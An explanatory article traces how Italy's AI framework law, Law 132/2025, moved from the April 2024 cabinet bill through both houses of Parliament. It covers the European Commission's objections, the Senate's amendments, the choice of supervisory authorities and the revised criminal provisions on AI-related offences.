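# How Italy's AI law (Law 132/2025) was made: from the cabinet's bill to the Gazzetta Ufficiale

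## The government's bill of April 2024 and how to follow it through Parliament

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's framework law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its official title is *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, or "Provisions and delegations to the government on artificial intelligence". The law lays down principles for developing and using AI, adds rules for fields such as health care, employment and the courts, names the public bodies in charge of supervision and amends the criminal code. It applies alongside the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies directly in every EU member state.

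The law began as a bill that Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved on 23 April 2024. It reached the Senate on 20 May as bill S. 1146. Parliament passed it in September 2025 with 28 articles instead of the original 26, many of them renumbered, and it entered into force on 10 October 2025.

### The route through Parliament

Italy's Parliament has two houses with equal powers, the Senate (Senato della Repubblica) and the Chamber of Deputies (Camera dei deputati). A bill becomes law only when both approve the same text, so if one house amends it, it goes back to the other. The Senate passed this bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber amended it on 25 June and returned it the next day, according to the title page of print 1146-B, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). When a bill comes back to the Senate, Article 104 of the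 Senate's rules allows senators to debate only the Chamber's changes. This limit applied at the sitting of 17 September 2025, recorded verbatim in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025).

Before a bill reaches the floor, a committee examines it, hears witnesses and votes on amendments. For S. 1146, two committees sat together in each house: the 8th (environment, communications, technological innovation) and 10th (health, labour, social affairs) in the Senate, and the IX (transport) and X (productive activities) in the Chamber. Senators Rosa and Minasi were the Senate's rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through committee and present it on the floor.

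Other committees send opinions to the joint committees. Print 1146-A, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), opens with those of the constitutional affairs, justice, EU policy and budget committees. Much of their content is advice, usually phrased as an invitation to consider a change. The budget committee's opinion carries more weight when it invokes Article 81 of the Constitution, which requires a source of funding for new spending. On 4 March 2025, the committee invoked Article 81 against more than forty amendments.

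A delegation is a clause that empowers the government to issue legislative decrees, which have the force of law, under criteria and a deadline set by Parliament. Much of the practical effect of S. 1146 depended on such decrees.

The bill was also labelled "linked to the budget" under Article 126-bis of the Senate's rules. The label applies to bills that the government announces as part of its public-finance plans, but it does not make them budget laws. Before such a bill goes to committee, the President of the Senate consults the budget committee and checks the text for provisions unrelated to its subject. Even with the label, S. 1146 took almost sixteen months from tabling to final vote.

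### The cabinet's decision and its reasons

Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, proposed the bill to the cabinet and later tabled it in the Senate. In its communiqué of 23 April, the cabinet said the bill aimed to strike a new balance between the opportunities of AI and the risks of misuse, under-use and harmful use (Consiglio dei ministri, 2024). It listed five fields of action: a national strategy, national authorities, promotional measures, copyright and criminal penalties. It also promised that the bill would not overlap with the AI Act and would cover only matters left to domestic law. The cabinet asked both houses to schedule the bill promptly.

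The government tabled the bill nearly four weeks after the cabinet meeting, and the communiqué does not quite match the tabled text. The communiqué lists the police among the bodies exempt on security grounds, but the tabled Article 6 exempts only the intelligence services, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and the armed forces. The communiqué also includes robustness and the economic value of data among the general principles, but neither appears in the tabled Article 3. Either the text changed after the meeting or the communiqué summarised an earlier draft, so only the Senate print is reliable evidence of what the government proposed.

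Much of the government's reasoning reached the Senate on 24 May, four days after the bill, in an impact analysis and a revised technical analysis. The supplement to S. 1146, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), prints both. The government began with a gap in Italian law, where statutes had mentioned AI since 2018 but only in fragments. It added that 5% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, below the European average. The bill therefore had two general objectives, to strengthen Italy's competitiveness and to guarantee citizens a reliable use of AI under human supervision. The government claimed to have added no rules of its own on anything the AI Act already governs, a choice it called "option zero".

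That claim was open to doubt within weeks. On 11 June 2024 the research services of the two houses published a dossier on the bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). It confirmed the explanatory report's statement that the bill's definition of "AI system" was identical to the European one. But the definition of "AI models" differed, and the dossier warned that this could cause harmonisation problems. The European Commission raised the same point that November.

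The supplement is also the best evidence of who drafted the bill. The prime minister's Department for Digital Transformation began the work, with help from the expert committee on the national AI strategy. The prime minister's office then took over coordination and brought in the ministries of defence, justice, economy, universities and health, and its own publishing department. It consulted the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, DG CONNECT, but held no public consultation. *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a draft from before the cabinet meeting, has marginal notes in its index that attribute Article 23, on labelling AI content, to a proposal from the "DTD", the digital department, and Article 24, on copyright, to one from the "DIE", the department for information and publishing.

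Alessio Butti, the undersecretary at the prime minister's office responsible for technological innovation, represented the government in committee. Minutes of the Senato della Repubblica show that he attended on 20 November 2024, when senators were explaining their amendments. He attended again on 16 July 2025, after the bill returned from the Chamber (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). His portfolio includes the Department for Digital Transformation, so the same office was involved at the start of the drafting and in committee.

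### Ahead of the AI Act, and behind another bill

The European Parliament had approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, but the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, gave its final approval only on 21 May. The Italian cabinet acted four weeks before that approval, and the bill reached the Senate one day before it. The regulation is dated 13 June and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. This timing explains why Article 1 of the tabled bill requires an interpretation in line with "European Union law" and does not cite the AI Act.

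The government considered its early start a merit, and its impact analysis presents the bill as anticipating the EU regulation's deadlines, which were then twelve months for governance and general-purpose systems and thirty-six for high-risk ones. In *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a commentary on Article 1, Burelli (2026) considers it questionable for a national legislature to settle choices that the EU had not yet fully worked out, both politically and for the relation between national and EU law. She also suspects that media attention to AI partly explains the hurry.

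The Senate already had a bill on AI, S. 1066, dated 12 March 2024. Its file, the Senato della Repubblica's *Norme per lo sviluppo e l'adozione di tecnologie di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), lists the proposers as senators Basso, Nicita, Misiani and Meloni. All four belong to the opposition Democratic Party, and Meloni is Marco Meloni, not the prime minister. The 8th committee took up the bill on 3 April and considered it again on 23 April, the day of the cabinet's decision. It was the only one under examination of the fourteen parliamentary bills on AI listed in the government's technical analysis.

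Both S. 1066 and the government's bill provide for labelling AI-generated content and for spaces where firms can test AI systems under supervision. S. 1066 proposed spending 300 million euros a year from 2024 to 2028 on AI development, 400 million a year for three years on training workers, and 50 million over three years on patents, while the government's bill included almost no new spending. The technical analysis does not credit S. 1066 as a source. Labelling was a common idea by then, and at least four of the other bills on the list, from both the opposition and the majority, dealt with it.

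The government presented its bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, the date on the Senate's prints. Burelli gives this date in a footnote, but her main text mistakenly gives 12 March, the date of a different bill, S. 1066.

### The 26 articles as tabled

Chapter I (Articles 1 to 6) sets out the principles. AI must respect fundamental rights, human autonomy and the democratic conduct of political life, and cybersecurity is a precondition throughout a system's life cycle. Children under fourteen need parental consent to use AI technologies. Those between fourteen and eighteen may consent for themselves to the processing of their data if the information they receive is clear. Article 5 steers public procurement towards suppliers that keep critical data in data centres in Italy.

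Chapter II (Articles 7 to 16) turns to particular sectors, and one idea recurs in it: AI may assist, but a person decides.

- **Health (7 to 9).** Doctors keep the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use, what its benefits are and what logic it follows. Article 8 declares health research with personal data by public and non-profit bodies to be of substantial public interest. The researchers need approval from an ethics committee and must notify the Garante, the data protection authority, which has thirty days to block the project. Article 9 creates an AI platform for local care under AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services. The budget committee's opinion in 1146-A puts its cost at 50 million euros from Italy's EU-backed recovery plan.
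- **Work and the professions (10 to 12).** Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and the labour ministry gains an observatory on its effects. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only in support of their own work, which must prevail, and must inform the client.
- **Public bodies and courts (13 to 15).** The official remains solely responsible for a decision in which AI played a part, and citizens must be able to know how the system works. The technical analysis recalls a 2019 judgment of the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which accepted automated decisions if the algorithm was open to knowledge and to judicial review. In the courts AI may serve to organise work and to search case law and legal writing, never to interpret the law or weigh evidence. Article 15 assigns disputes over the functioning of an AI system to the ordinary tribunal.
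- **Cybersecurity (16).** ACN receives the task of promoting AI as a resource for national cybersecurity.

Chapter III (Articles 17 to 22) deals with institutions and money. A committee of ministers approves a national AI strategy at least every two years. Article 18 designates two existing agencies as the national AI authorities. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) accredits and monitors the bodies that check AI systems for conformity, while ACN supervises, inspects and imposes penalties. The impact analysis justifies the choice by the agencies' existing expertise. It also calls them independent, which is hard to accept in full because AgID's own budget for 2024–2026 took effect through a decree of the undersecretary for innovation.

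Article 19 allocates 300,000 euros a year for two years to AI trials in the foreign ministry's services. Article 20 extends tax relief for returning workers to AI researchers and lets gifted pupils take courses in higher education. Article 21, the largest financial item, permits equity investments of up to one billion euros in firms working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications, as Il Sussidiario reported. The money comes from existing venture-capital resources and is invested through dedicated funds and alongside funds run by the state-controlled manager CDP Venture Capital.

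Article 22 contains the two delegations. One gives the government twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, including provisions on training for citizens, students and professionals. The other covers unlawful uses of AI, including new offences, tools to block or remove illegal content, and a revision of procedure. The bill's title nevertheless used the singular "delega", which the joint committees corrected to "deleghe". A text with the singular in its title is therefore usually based on the government's version.

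Chapter IV protects users and authors. Article 23 required a visible "IA" mark or an audio announcement on AI content that presents false facts as real, except for openly creative or satirical work. The communications regulator, AGCOM, was to write the detailed rules, but the Senate removed the article. Article 24 adapts copyright law to works people create with the help of AI. Chapter V consists of Article 25, which increases penalties for crimes committed with AI and punishes the harmful spread of deceptive AI-generated content. Article 26 is a financial neutrality clause.

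### Which print proves what

Parliament prints the bill again at each stage under a nearly identical title, so the number is the only reliable way to cite a version. The text the Senate approved went to the Chamber as C. 2316, the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). For the last reading, the joint committees issued 1146-C, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), with an annex of the same title.

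| Print | Date | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1146 | 20 May 2024 | The government's text before any amendment |
| Supplement, Senato della Repubblica | 24 May 2024 (analyses received) | The government's reasons and the history of the drafting |
| 1146-A, Senato della Repubblica | 19 March 2025 | The joint committees' changes, in a column beside the government's text; the other committees' opinions |
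| C. 2316, Camera dei deputati | 20 March 2025 | The text that the Senate passed |
| 1146-B, Senato della Repubblica | 26 June 2025 | The Chamber's changes, in a column beside the Senate's text |
| 1146-C, Senato della Repubblica | 30 July 2025 | The committees' text for the final reading; in the annex, the amendments they examined and the outcome of each |

Article numbers are the most common source of confusion. The government's text and the committee opinions in 1146-A use the bill's original numbering, while C. 2316 and the later prints use the law's. Most of the original numbers also appear in the law, but they refer to different provisions.

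| Subject | Article in S. 1146 | Article in the law | Subject of the old number in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 12 | 13 | Observatory on AI at work |
| Courts | 14 | 15 | Public administration |
| AgID and ACN | 18 | 20 | Cybersecurity |
| Delegations | 22 | 24 | Young people and sport |
| Criminal provisions | 25 | 26 | Copyright |

Articles 1 to 8 kept their numbers. A new Article 9, on personal data, moved the articles after it up by one, and a new Article 16, a further delegation on data and algorithms for training AI, moved those after it up by one more. Removing the old Article 23 lowered the later numbers by one, so copyright moved only from 24 to 25 and the neutrality clause from 26 to 27. Article 28 is also new. The Camera dei deputati dossier on C. 2316 describes it as covering functions of ACN and duties to report security incidents.

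## The European Commission's objections and how the Senate answered them

The government notified the bill to the European Commission on 2 August 2024, three weeks after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission replied in November with a list of objections. In March 2025 the Senate's joint committees rewrote or cut most of the provisions the Commission had objected to, but kept the government's choice of supervisory bodies.

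### Why Italy had to notify the draft

Directive (EU) 2015/1535 lets the Commission and the other member states examine national rules that could obstruct trade before those rules take effect. Under Article 5(1) of the directive, a state must send the Commission every draft "technical regulation", a category that covers requirements for products and for online services. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, identifies two parts of the bill, S. 1146, that fall into this category. They are Article 5(1)(d), on where suppliers to public bodies keep data, and Article 23(1)(b) and (c), on labels for AI content and the duties of video platforms.

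Notification starts a three-month standstill, during which the state may not adopt the draft. If the Commission issues a detailed opinion in that time, a formal finding that the draft may obstruct free movement, Article 6(2) extends the standstill to four months in total for rules on services and six months for most other technical rules. For a notification of 2 August 2024, the standstill therefore ended in early December 2024 or early February 2025. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, estimates December. The Senate voted on 20 March 2025, after both dates.

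A state that receives a detailed opinion can still adopt the text, but it must tell the Commission how it intends to respond. If it adopts the text unchanged, the Commission can open infringement proceedings under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which can end in the Court of Justice. According to Agrati, the opinion on S. 1146 included this warning. The Court has also held, in *Unilever Italia* (C-443/98), that national courts must refuse to apply a rule adopted during the standstill.

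The Senate's EU policy committee and the law firm Hogan Lovells date the Commission's opinion on the Italian bill, C(2024) 7814, to 5 November 2024, while Agrati and Burelli give 4 November. On 20 November the committee still found no conflict with EU law in the bill. A week later it listed the Commission's objections and, assuming that Parliament would respect them, cleared the senators' amendments. Senate print 1146-A contains both committee opinions. The second also cites two judgments, *Fratelli Variola* and *Amsterdam Bulb*, in which the Court of Justice barred states from repeating an EU regulation in national law and so hiding its European origin.

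The objections may not all have had the same legal weight. Burelli writes that the formal challenge covered only Articles 5(1)(d) and 23, because the other provisions were not technical rules. The Senate committee attributes all the objections it lists to the detailed opinion. Both accounts could be right if the Commission combined a detailed opinion with ordinary comments, which a state need only take into account as far as possible. The Commission could still bring a case over any provision that conflicted with the AI Act.

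### The objections and the new wording

The table follows the committee's summary of 27 November and compares the two columns of print 1146-A. It uses the article numbers of the government's bill.

| Article | The Commission's objection | Government's text | Senate's text | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1(2) | Refer specifically to the AI Act | Interpretation in line with "European Union law" | Interpretation in line with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Yes |
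| 2 | "AI models" differs from the EU definition; refer to the AI Act's definitions without copying them | Its own definitions of AI systems and models | References to Article 3, points 1 and 63, of the AI Act | Yes, but one ambiguity remains |
| 5(1)(d) | Clarify "critical" data and limit the term to national security interests | Preference for suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Public bodies "may" prefer suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy | Mostly not |
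| 7(3) | Tell patients only that AI is in use | Information on use, benefits and decision logic | Information on use | Yes |
| 12(1) | Remove limits on AI that is not high-risk | Use "permitted exclusively" for support tasks | Use "aimed solely at" support tasks | In wording only |
| 14(1) | Align with Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which allows for low-risk uses in sensitive fields | AI "exclusively" for organising work and legal research | No closed list; decisions reserved to the magistrate | Largely |
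| 18, 22 | Authorities need the independence required by Directive (EU) 2016/680 | AgID and ACN | AgID and ACN | No |
| 22(3) | Article 99 of the AI Act already has rules on penalties | Power to regulate unlawful uses "organically" | Power to "adapt and specify" the rules on unlawful development and use | In part |
| 23(1)(b) | The visible "IA" mark overlaps with Article 50 of the AI Act and goes beyond it | Mark or audio announcement | Deleted | Yes |
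| 23(1)(c) | Unclear how the platform duties avoid overlapping with Article 50 | Duties for video-sharing platforms | Deleted | Yes |

The joint committees suspended their work on 27 November and resumed on 11 March 2025. The rapporteurs presented thirteen amendments that day and had added four more by the next (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). Voting began on the evening of 18 March. Undersecretary Butti, for the government, supported the rapporteurs' changes to Articles 1, 2 and 7, and on 19 March he proposed new wording for their amendments on professionals, courts and the delegations (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). In a later commentary, Burelli credits the new Article 1 to an amendment "of parliamentary origin". That is formally correct, but the amendment, 1.100, came from the rapporteurs and had the government's support.

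The new definitions solved most of the problem in Article 2. But point 63 of the AI Act defines *general-purpose* AI models, so the Italian text uses the broad term "AI models" to mean only general-purpose ones. The commentary *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* traces this ambiguity to the bill's first wording. The committees also added a sentence that refers to the AI Act's definitions for anything the Italian law does not expressly cover. Agrati warns that readers could take this to mean that the EU regulation applies only where Italian law has no rule, when in fact it applies directly. She would have preferred to delete the article.

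The Senate's change on data centres did less than the new wording suggests. Amendment 5.13 replaced "critical" with "strategic" without defining the new word or tying it to national security. It made the preference for Italian sites optional, but extended it to suppliers' arrangements for disaster recovery and business continuity. Burelli notes that three other amendments, 5.15 to 5.17, would have treated data centres in other EU countries the same as Italian ones. The joint committees rejected all three on 18 March. They also added a clause to Article 6 requiring public bodies to run their AI systems on servers in Italy, except for military operations abroad. Agrati finds that Article 5 still contains an unjustified preference based on nationality.

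The committees changed both the substance and the wording of the delegation on unlawful uses. They removed the power the government had requested to create further offences wherever AI endangered a legally protected interest. They kept the proposed offence of failing to adopt security measures, but only where the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. A separate clause now ties administrative penalties for breaches of the AI Act to the limits in Article 99 of that Act.

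### What patients are entitled to know

Article 7(3) is the clearest case of the Senate doing what the Commission asked. The Commission objected to its provision for information on benefits and decision logic because this went beyond the AI Act. The rapporteurs' amendment 7.100 removed both elements, and the joint committees approved it on 18 March with Butti's support. The new paragraph gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. The same wording appears in C. 2316, the text the Senate sent to the Camera dei deputati.

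Burelli had also argued for a cut because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already ensures transparency when automated processing leads to sensitive decisions about health. A parallel Italian duty could therefore hide from patients that their rights come directly from EU law.

That argument does not cover every patient. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about a system's logic, mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 7(5) of the bill leaves every medical decision to a doctor. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's suggestion could therefore fall outside the GDPR rule. In removing the overlap with EU law, the Senate deleted text that would have helped such a patient.

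### Professionals and courts

The Commission wanted fewer limits on AI in the professions and the courts, but the Senate's own justice committee asked for more in its opinion of 20 November 2024.

For lawyers, accountants and other professionals, it suggested that notice to the client should be in writing and signed by the client, and that the contract should be void without it. It also proposed that clients could insist on work done without AI, and that professionals should state separately how using AI affected their fee. The joint committees adopted none of this and left the paragraph on informing clients unchanged.

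The Senate did little more to meet the Commission's objections. Amendment 12.100 changed "permitted exclusively" to "aimed solely at", wording Butti had proposed. Agrati sees the new version as somewhat more permissive, since it describes a purpose and no longer grants a limited permission. But it keeps the word "solely" and the requirement that the professional's own intellectual work must prevail. Both apply whatever the system's level of risk, which is what the Commission had objected to.

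The rules on courts changed much more. Article 14 of the original bill restricted AI to a closed list of supporting tasks. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems for the courts covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Burelli concluded that the Italian limit went further than the regulation and conflicted with its rules for classifying high-risk systems.

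The new text drops the closed list. Wherever courts use AI, the magistrate alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and which measures to adopt. "Magistrate" here covers both judges and prosecutors, who belong to the same profession in Italy. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services and administrative tasks, and the justice minister promotes training.

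The change was still in dispute on the last day of committee work. The version published on the morning of 19 March referred to AI used "for the organisation and simplification" of judicial activity. The justice committee asked that day for the original limits to be restored. The joint committees instead removed the reference to organisation and simplification from their print of 19 March, so the magistrate's exclusive power to decide covers every use of AI in court.

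One new restriction added to the text requires the ordinary courts to get the justice ministry's authorisation before testing or using any AI system, including low-risk tools, until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act. The ministry must consult AgID and ACN before giving authorisation. The opposition Five Star Movement proposed giving the judiciary's self-governing council, the Consiglio superiore della magistratura, a joint role in these authorisations, but the text the Senate passed does not include the proposal.

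### Government agencies as supervisors

The Commission's remark on Article 18 did not visibly change the choice of authorities. The Commission had reminded Italy that these authorities must be as independent as Directive (EU) 2016/680 requires data protection authorities to be in policing and criminal justice. Under that directive, members of a data protection authority may not take instructions from anyone. Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies this standard to the supervision of high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. For other systems, Article 70 requires the authorities to act independently and impartially but does not require them to follow the directive's model.

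The argument for an independent authority is that the two agencies are too close to the government they would have to supervise. The prime minister appoints ACN's director general and has overall responsibility for cybersecurity policy. AgID's budget takes effect through a government decree. The committee that coordinates the two agencies sits in the prime minister's office, and its third member is the head of the Department for Digital Transformation, which began drafting the bill. Article 6 also exempts ACN's own work on national cybersecurity from the law.

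The obvious alternative was the Garante, which already supervises how the police use personal data and has the required independence. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told Parliament and the government in March 2024 that his authority had the competence and independence needed to apply the AI Act.

The government responded by pointing to the agencies' existing expertise. In July 2024 it also assured the budget committee that they could do the new work with their current staff and resources. Article 18(3) leaves the Garante's powers intact.

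These arguments are reasonable for most AI systems, but they do not resolve the Commission's objection on the police, migration and the courts. Experience does not make the agencies independent, and the Garante does not become a supervisor under the AI Act by keeping its existing powers. The Senate could have made the Garante the supervisor for those three areas only and left the rest to the agencies, much as it gave the financial regulators supervision of their own sector.

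Instead, the Senate made the government's choice firmer. The tabled bill had left the formal designations under the AI Act to a later decree. Amendment 18.100 deleted that clause and designated the authorities in Article 18, with AgID as notifying authority and ACN as market surveillance authority and EU contact point. An addition to the delegation calls for the surveillance authority to have inspection powers, including unannounced visits. The constitutional affairs and EU policy committees had both suggested setting out how the coordination committee should work and what principles should govern its dealings with independent authorities. The Senate gave the financial regulators a seat on the committee when their subjects come up, but added no such principles.

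### The end of the "IA" label

Article 23 contained the most detailed duties in the bill. The author of the content, or the holder of the economic rights in it, had to add the "IA" mark or an audio equivalent at the beginning and end, and again after every advertising break. Video-sharing platforms had to protect the general public from deceptive AI content and give users a way to declare that an uploaded video contained AI-generated material. AGCOM could penalize those who failed to label content.

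Article 50 of the AI Act has the same aim but fewer detailed requirements. Providers must make AI output detectable as artificial, and those who use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose it. The regulation does not require an Italian acronym or say that it must be repeated after advertisements. Burelli considered deleting the labelling rule one of the changes Italy could not postpone. She thought the platform duties were unlawful even if they added nothing to the AI Act, because they had the same objectives as rules that already applied directly.

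The joint committees deleted all of Article 23 on 18 or 19 March 2025. Their print of 19 March marks it "Soppresso" (deleted) but gives no amendment number. None of the amendments that the rapporteurs presented on 11 and 12 March concerned the article, so another senator probably proposed the deletion. The Commission had objected only to letters (b) and (c), but the committees also removed letter (a), which would have added a mention of AI to an existing broadcasting rule.

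The deletion left Italian audiences without a specific labelling rule until the European duties in Article 50, then due to apply from August 2026, took effect. It also removed AGCOM's role in labelling, though the Chamber later brought the regulator back into the bill in a different capacity.

### A promise of no new obligations

On 18 March the joint committees also added a general safeguard to Article 3, which appears as paragraph 4-bis in print 1146-A and is now Article 3(5) of the law. It states that the law "does not produce new obligations" beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The government had earlier claimed that the bill would add nothing to what the AI Act already governs, and the clause wrote that claim into law.

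The clause's effect depends on what counts as an obligation "for AI systems". Under the law, a lawyer must tell a client about the AI tools used in a case, a court needs ministerial authorisation to use AI, and a child under fourteen needs parental consent. The AI Act contains no equivalent general rules. If the clause covers such duties, it contradicts the law's other articles and could deprive them of effect. If it covers only technical and commercial requirements for the systems, these duties still apply, and the clause doesn't resolve the Commission's objection to limits on professionals.

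The second reading is more plausible, since Parliament is unlikely to have written detailed rules only to cancel them in Article 3. A company facing a doubtful requirement can still use the clause to ask a court to interpret the Italian rule no more strictly than the AI Act. If the two laws directly conflicted, the court would have to follow the AI Act even without the clause.

The clause also does not address duplication. Under the case law that the EU policy committee cited, a national rule can be unlawful because it repeats a regulation, even if it adds no burden. Agrati expects Italian officials to turn first to the national text, which is closer to hand, and to leave any conflict with EU law to the courts. Writing in July 2025, after the Chamber's vote, she still saw a risk of infringement proceedings.

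## What else the Senate changed before its first vote in March 2025

The Senate also rewrote parts of the bill that the Commission had left alone. It cut back the new criminal penalties, exempted some police work, gave the financial regulators a formal role and opened health-data research to private companies. It made most of these changes in the nine days before the vote of 20 March 2025, and a few began as opposition amendments.

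### Ten months in committee, two days on the floor

The joint committees held hearings before considering amendments. Senator Basso of the opposition Democratic Party later said that many witnesses had asked for closer alignment with the AI Act. He also said that the professions had disagreed so widely about Article 12 that his group proposed deleting it (minutes in Senato della Repubblica, *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite*, 2024).

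On 20 November 2024 senators presented their amendments to Articles 1 to 18 in fifty minutes, and a week later they presented the rest in fifteen. When work resumed on 11 March, the rapporteurs, Minasi of the Lega and Rosa of Brothers of Italy, went through the amendments to the whole bill in eighty minutes, and the government agreed with them each time. Senator Fregolent of Italia Viva complained on the floor that the committees had examined the bill for about a year and then dealt with the amendments in a day and a half, including a night sitting (Senato della Repubblica, *287a seduta pubblica, resoconto stenografico*, 2025).

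The committees' text is dated 19 March, and the floor debate opened at 17:18 that day. Senator Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance protested that the rapporteurs had presented the bill before senators had the text. The Senate voted on the articles the next day.

The opposition did secure some changes. The "no new obligations" provision in Article 3 came from parallel amendments by the Democratic Party and Italia Viva (3.1 and 3.2), in wording the rapporteurs had proposed. Senator Aurora Floridia, then sitting with the Greens and Left Alliance, obtained a clause protecting the powers of regional and local bodies.

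Basso's amendment 4.6, also reworded, changed Article 4(3). The government's text let people object to "incorrect" processing of their data, while the new text gives them a right to object to "authorised" processing. Italia Viva tried and failed to change this to "unauthorised" on the floor. The new wording makes sense, though it looks like a slip, because unlawful processing is forbidden anyway and a right to object matters most where the processing is otherwise lawful.

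### How the budget rule limited amendments

Article 81 of the Constitution had an unusually strong effect on this bill because the bill was labelled "linked to the budget". Under Article 126-bis of the Senate's rules, an amendment to such a bill is inadmissible if the budget committee opposes it on Article 81 grounds. On 11 March, the joint committees' chair, Zaffini, applied the rule to the 44 amendments on the budget committee's first list. Nearly half of them concerned the national AI strategy. Others would have funded the labour ministry's observatory or set up a fund to improve workers' skills.

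The most important amendment to be dropped was 18.1, in which Basso proposed an independent authority for AI and neurotechnologies in place of AgID and ACN. He praised both agencies in their own fields but thought them too specialised for the job. The budget committee twice postponed its opinion and then invoked Article 81 on 18 March, so the Senate never voted on the main alternative to the government's choice of supervisors.

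Some proposals survived because they were rewritten to cost less. The budget committee blocked the first two versions of amendment 8.0.1, a Democratic Party plan for trials using health data. The third version only required the health minister to issue a decree on the subject. The committee accepted it, and it became Article 9 of the law.

Basso also reworked his proposed technology-transfer fund (21.0.1) until the committee's opposition was only "simple", meaning that it did not cite Article 81. The Senate could then vote on the fund, and rejected it. The budget rule limited the options, but the majority also rejected proposals that complied with it.

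### The criminal provisions stayed, with fewer offences

The justice committee wanted more time to work on the bill's criminal law provisions. In a 20 November 2024 opinion drafted by Giulia Bongiorno, it asked the joint committees to consider moving two parts of the bill into separate legislation: Article 25, on crimes, and Article 22's delegation on unlawful uses of AI. The committee argued that these parts affected the whole system of criminal law and procedure, and that it should examine them itself and draft coherent rules for every type of crime involving AI.

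The joint committees kept both parts but cut them back. Senate Print 1146-A shows the two versions of Article 25 (now Article 26 of the law) side by side.

| Provision | Government's text | Joint committees' text |
|---|---|---|
| General aggravating circumstance (criminal code, Art. 61) | Applies if AI was an insidious means, hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences worse | Unchanged |
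| Deceiving citizens in the exercise of political rights (Art. 294) | Higher penalty if committed with AI | Two to six years in prison if the deception uses AI |
| Harmful deepfakes (new Art. 612-quater) | One to five years | Unchanged |
| Impersonation, price manipulation, fraud, computer fraud, money laundering, use of illicit proceeds, self-laundering | Specific aggravating circumstance for AI in each | All seven deleted |
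| Market rigging (civil code, Art. 2637) | Two to seven years if committed with AI | Unchanged |
| Market manipulation (financial markets code, Art. 185) | Higher penalty if committed with AI | Two to seven years and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million |
| Text and data extraction in breach of copyright law | New offence | Unchanged |

The seven deletions matter most. Under the government's text, any use of AI in a fraud would have been an aggravating circumstance. Now a prosecutor must rely on the general aggravating circumstance and show that the AI system made the crime more insidious, harder to defend against or more damaging. A fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling of an email would probably avoid the heavier penalty.

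The Senate left the deepfake offence unchanged. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could pass as genuine. The victim normally has to file a complaint. Prosecutors can act on their own initiative if the victim is legally incapable because of age or infirmity, if the offence targets a public authority because of its functions, or if the case is connected with another crime they can prosecute without a complaint.

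In the delegation on unlawful uses of AI, the committees dropped the power to create further offences and a planned aggravating circumstance for intentional crimes. Instead, the government must clarify when people and companies are liable for offences involving AI, taking into account how much control they actually had over the system. It must also protect injured parties in civil cases, including through rules on the burden of proof, and regulate the use of AI in criminal investigations.

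On 19 March the justice committee also objected to a clause in the rapporteurs' amendment 22.100 that allowed the government to depart from the usual limits on penalties when it adapted Italian sanctions to the AI Act. The committee noted that the Constitutional Court requires a delegation of legislative power in criminal matters to specify the type and maximum level of punishment. The joint committees kept the clause.

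On the floor, Senator Bazoli of the Democratic Party regretted that the government had not accepted an opinion that all the groups had agreed on. The Senate then rejected amendment 14.302, which would have required the justice ministry to consult the judiciary's governing council and the national bar council before regulating AI in the courts. The justice committee had also suggested this consultation.

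### Financial regulators and the police

The government's bill did not mention the financial regulators. On 20 November 2024 the Senate's EU policy committee suggested naming the Bank of Italy for credit, CONSOB for financial markets and IVASS for insurance. The new Article 18 confirms all three as market surveillance authorities under Article 74(6) of the AI Act. They also advise on monitoring the national strategy. Existing rules on financial-technology trials continue to apply to AI systems intended for financial institutions.

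The word "remains" accurately describes the regulators' role, because Article 74(6) already assigns high-risk AI used in financial services to the authorities that supervise the institutions concerned, unless a member state chooses another arrangement. The amendment therefore settled a possible conflict with ACN more than it created a new power.

The Senate partly restored an exemption for the police that the cabinet had announced but left out of the tabled bill. The new wording exempts police activities that, for national security purposes, prevent or combat the offences in Article 9(1)(b) and (b-ter) of Law 146/2006, including terrorism. Police investigating an ordinary burglary therefore remain subject to the law. Exempt activities must still respect constitutional rights and the democratic conduct of political life.

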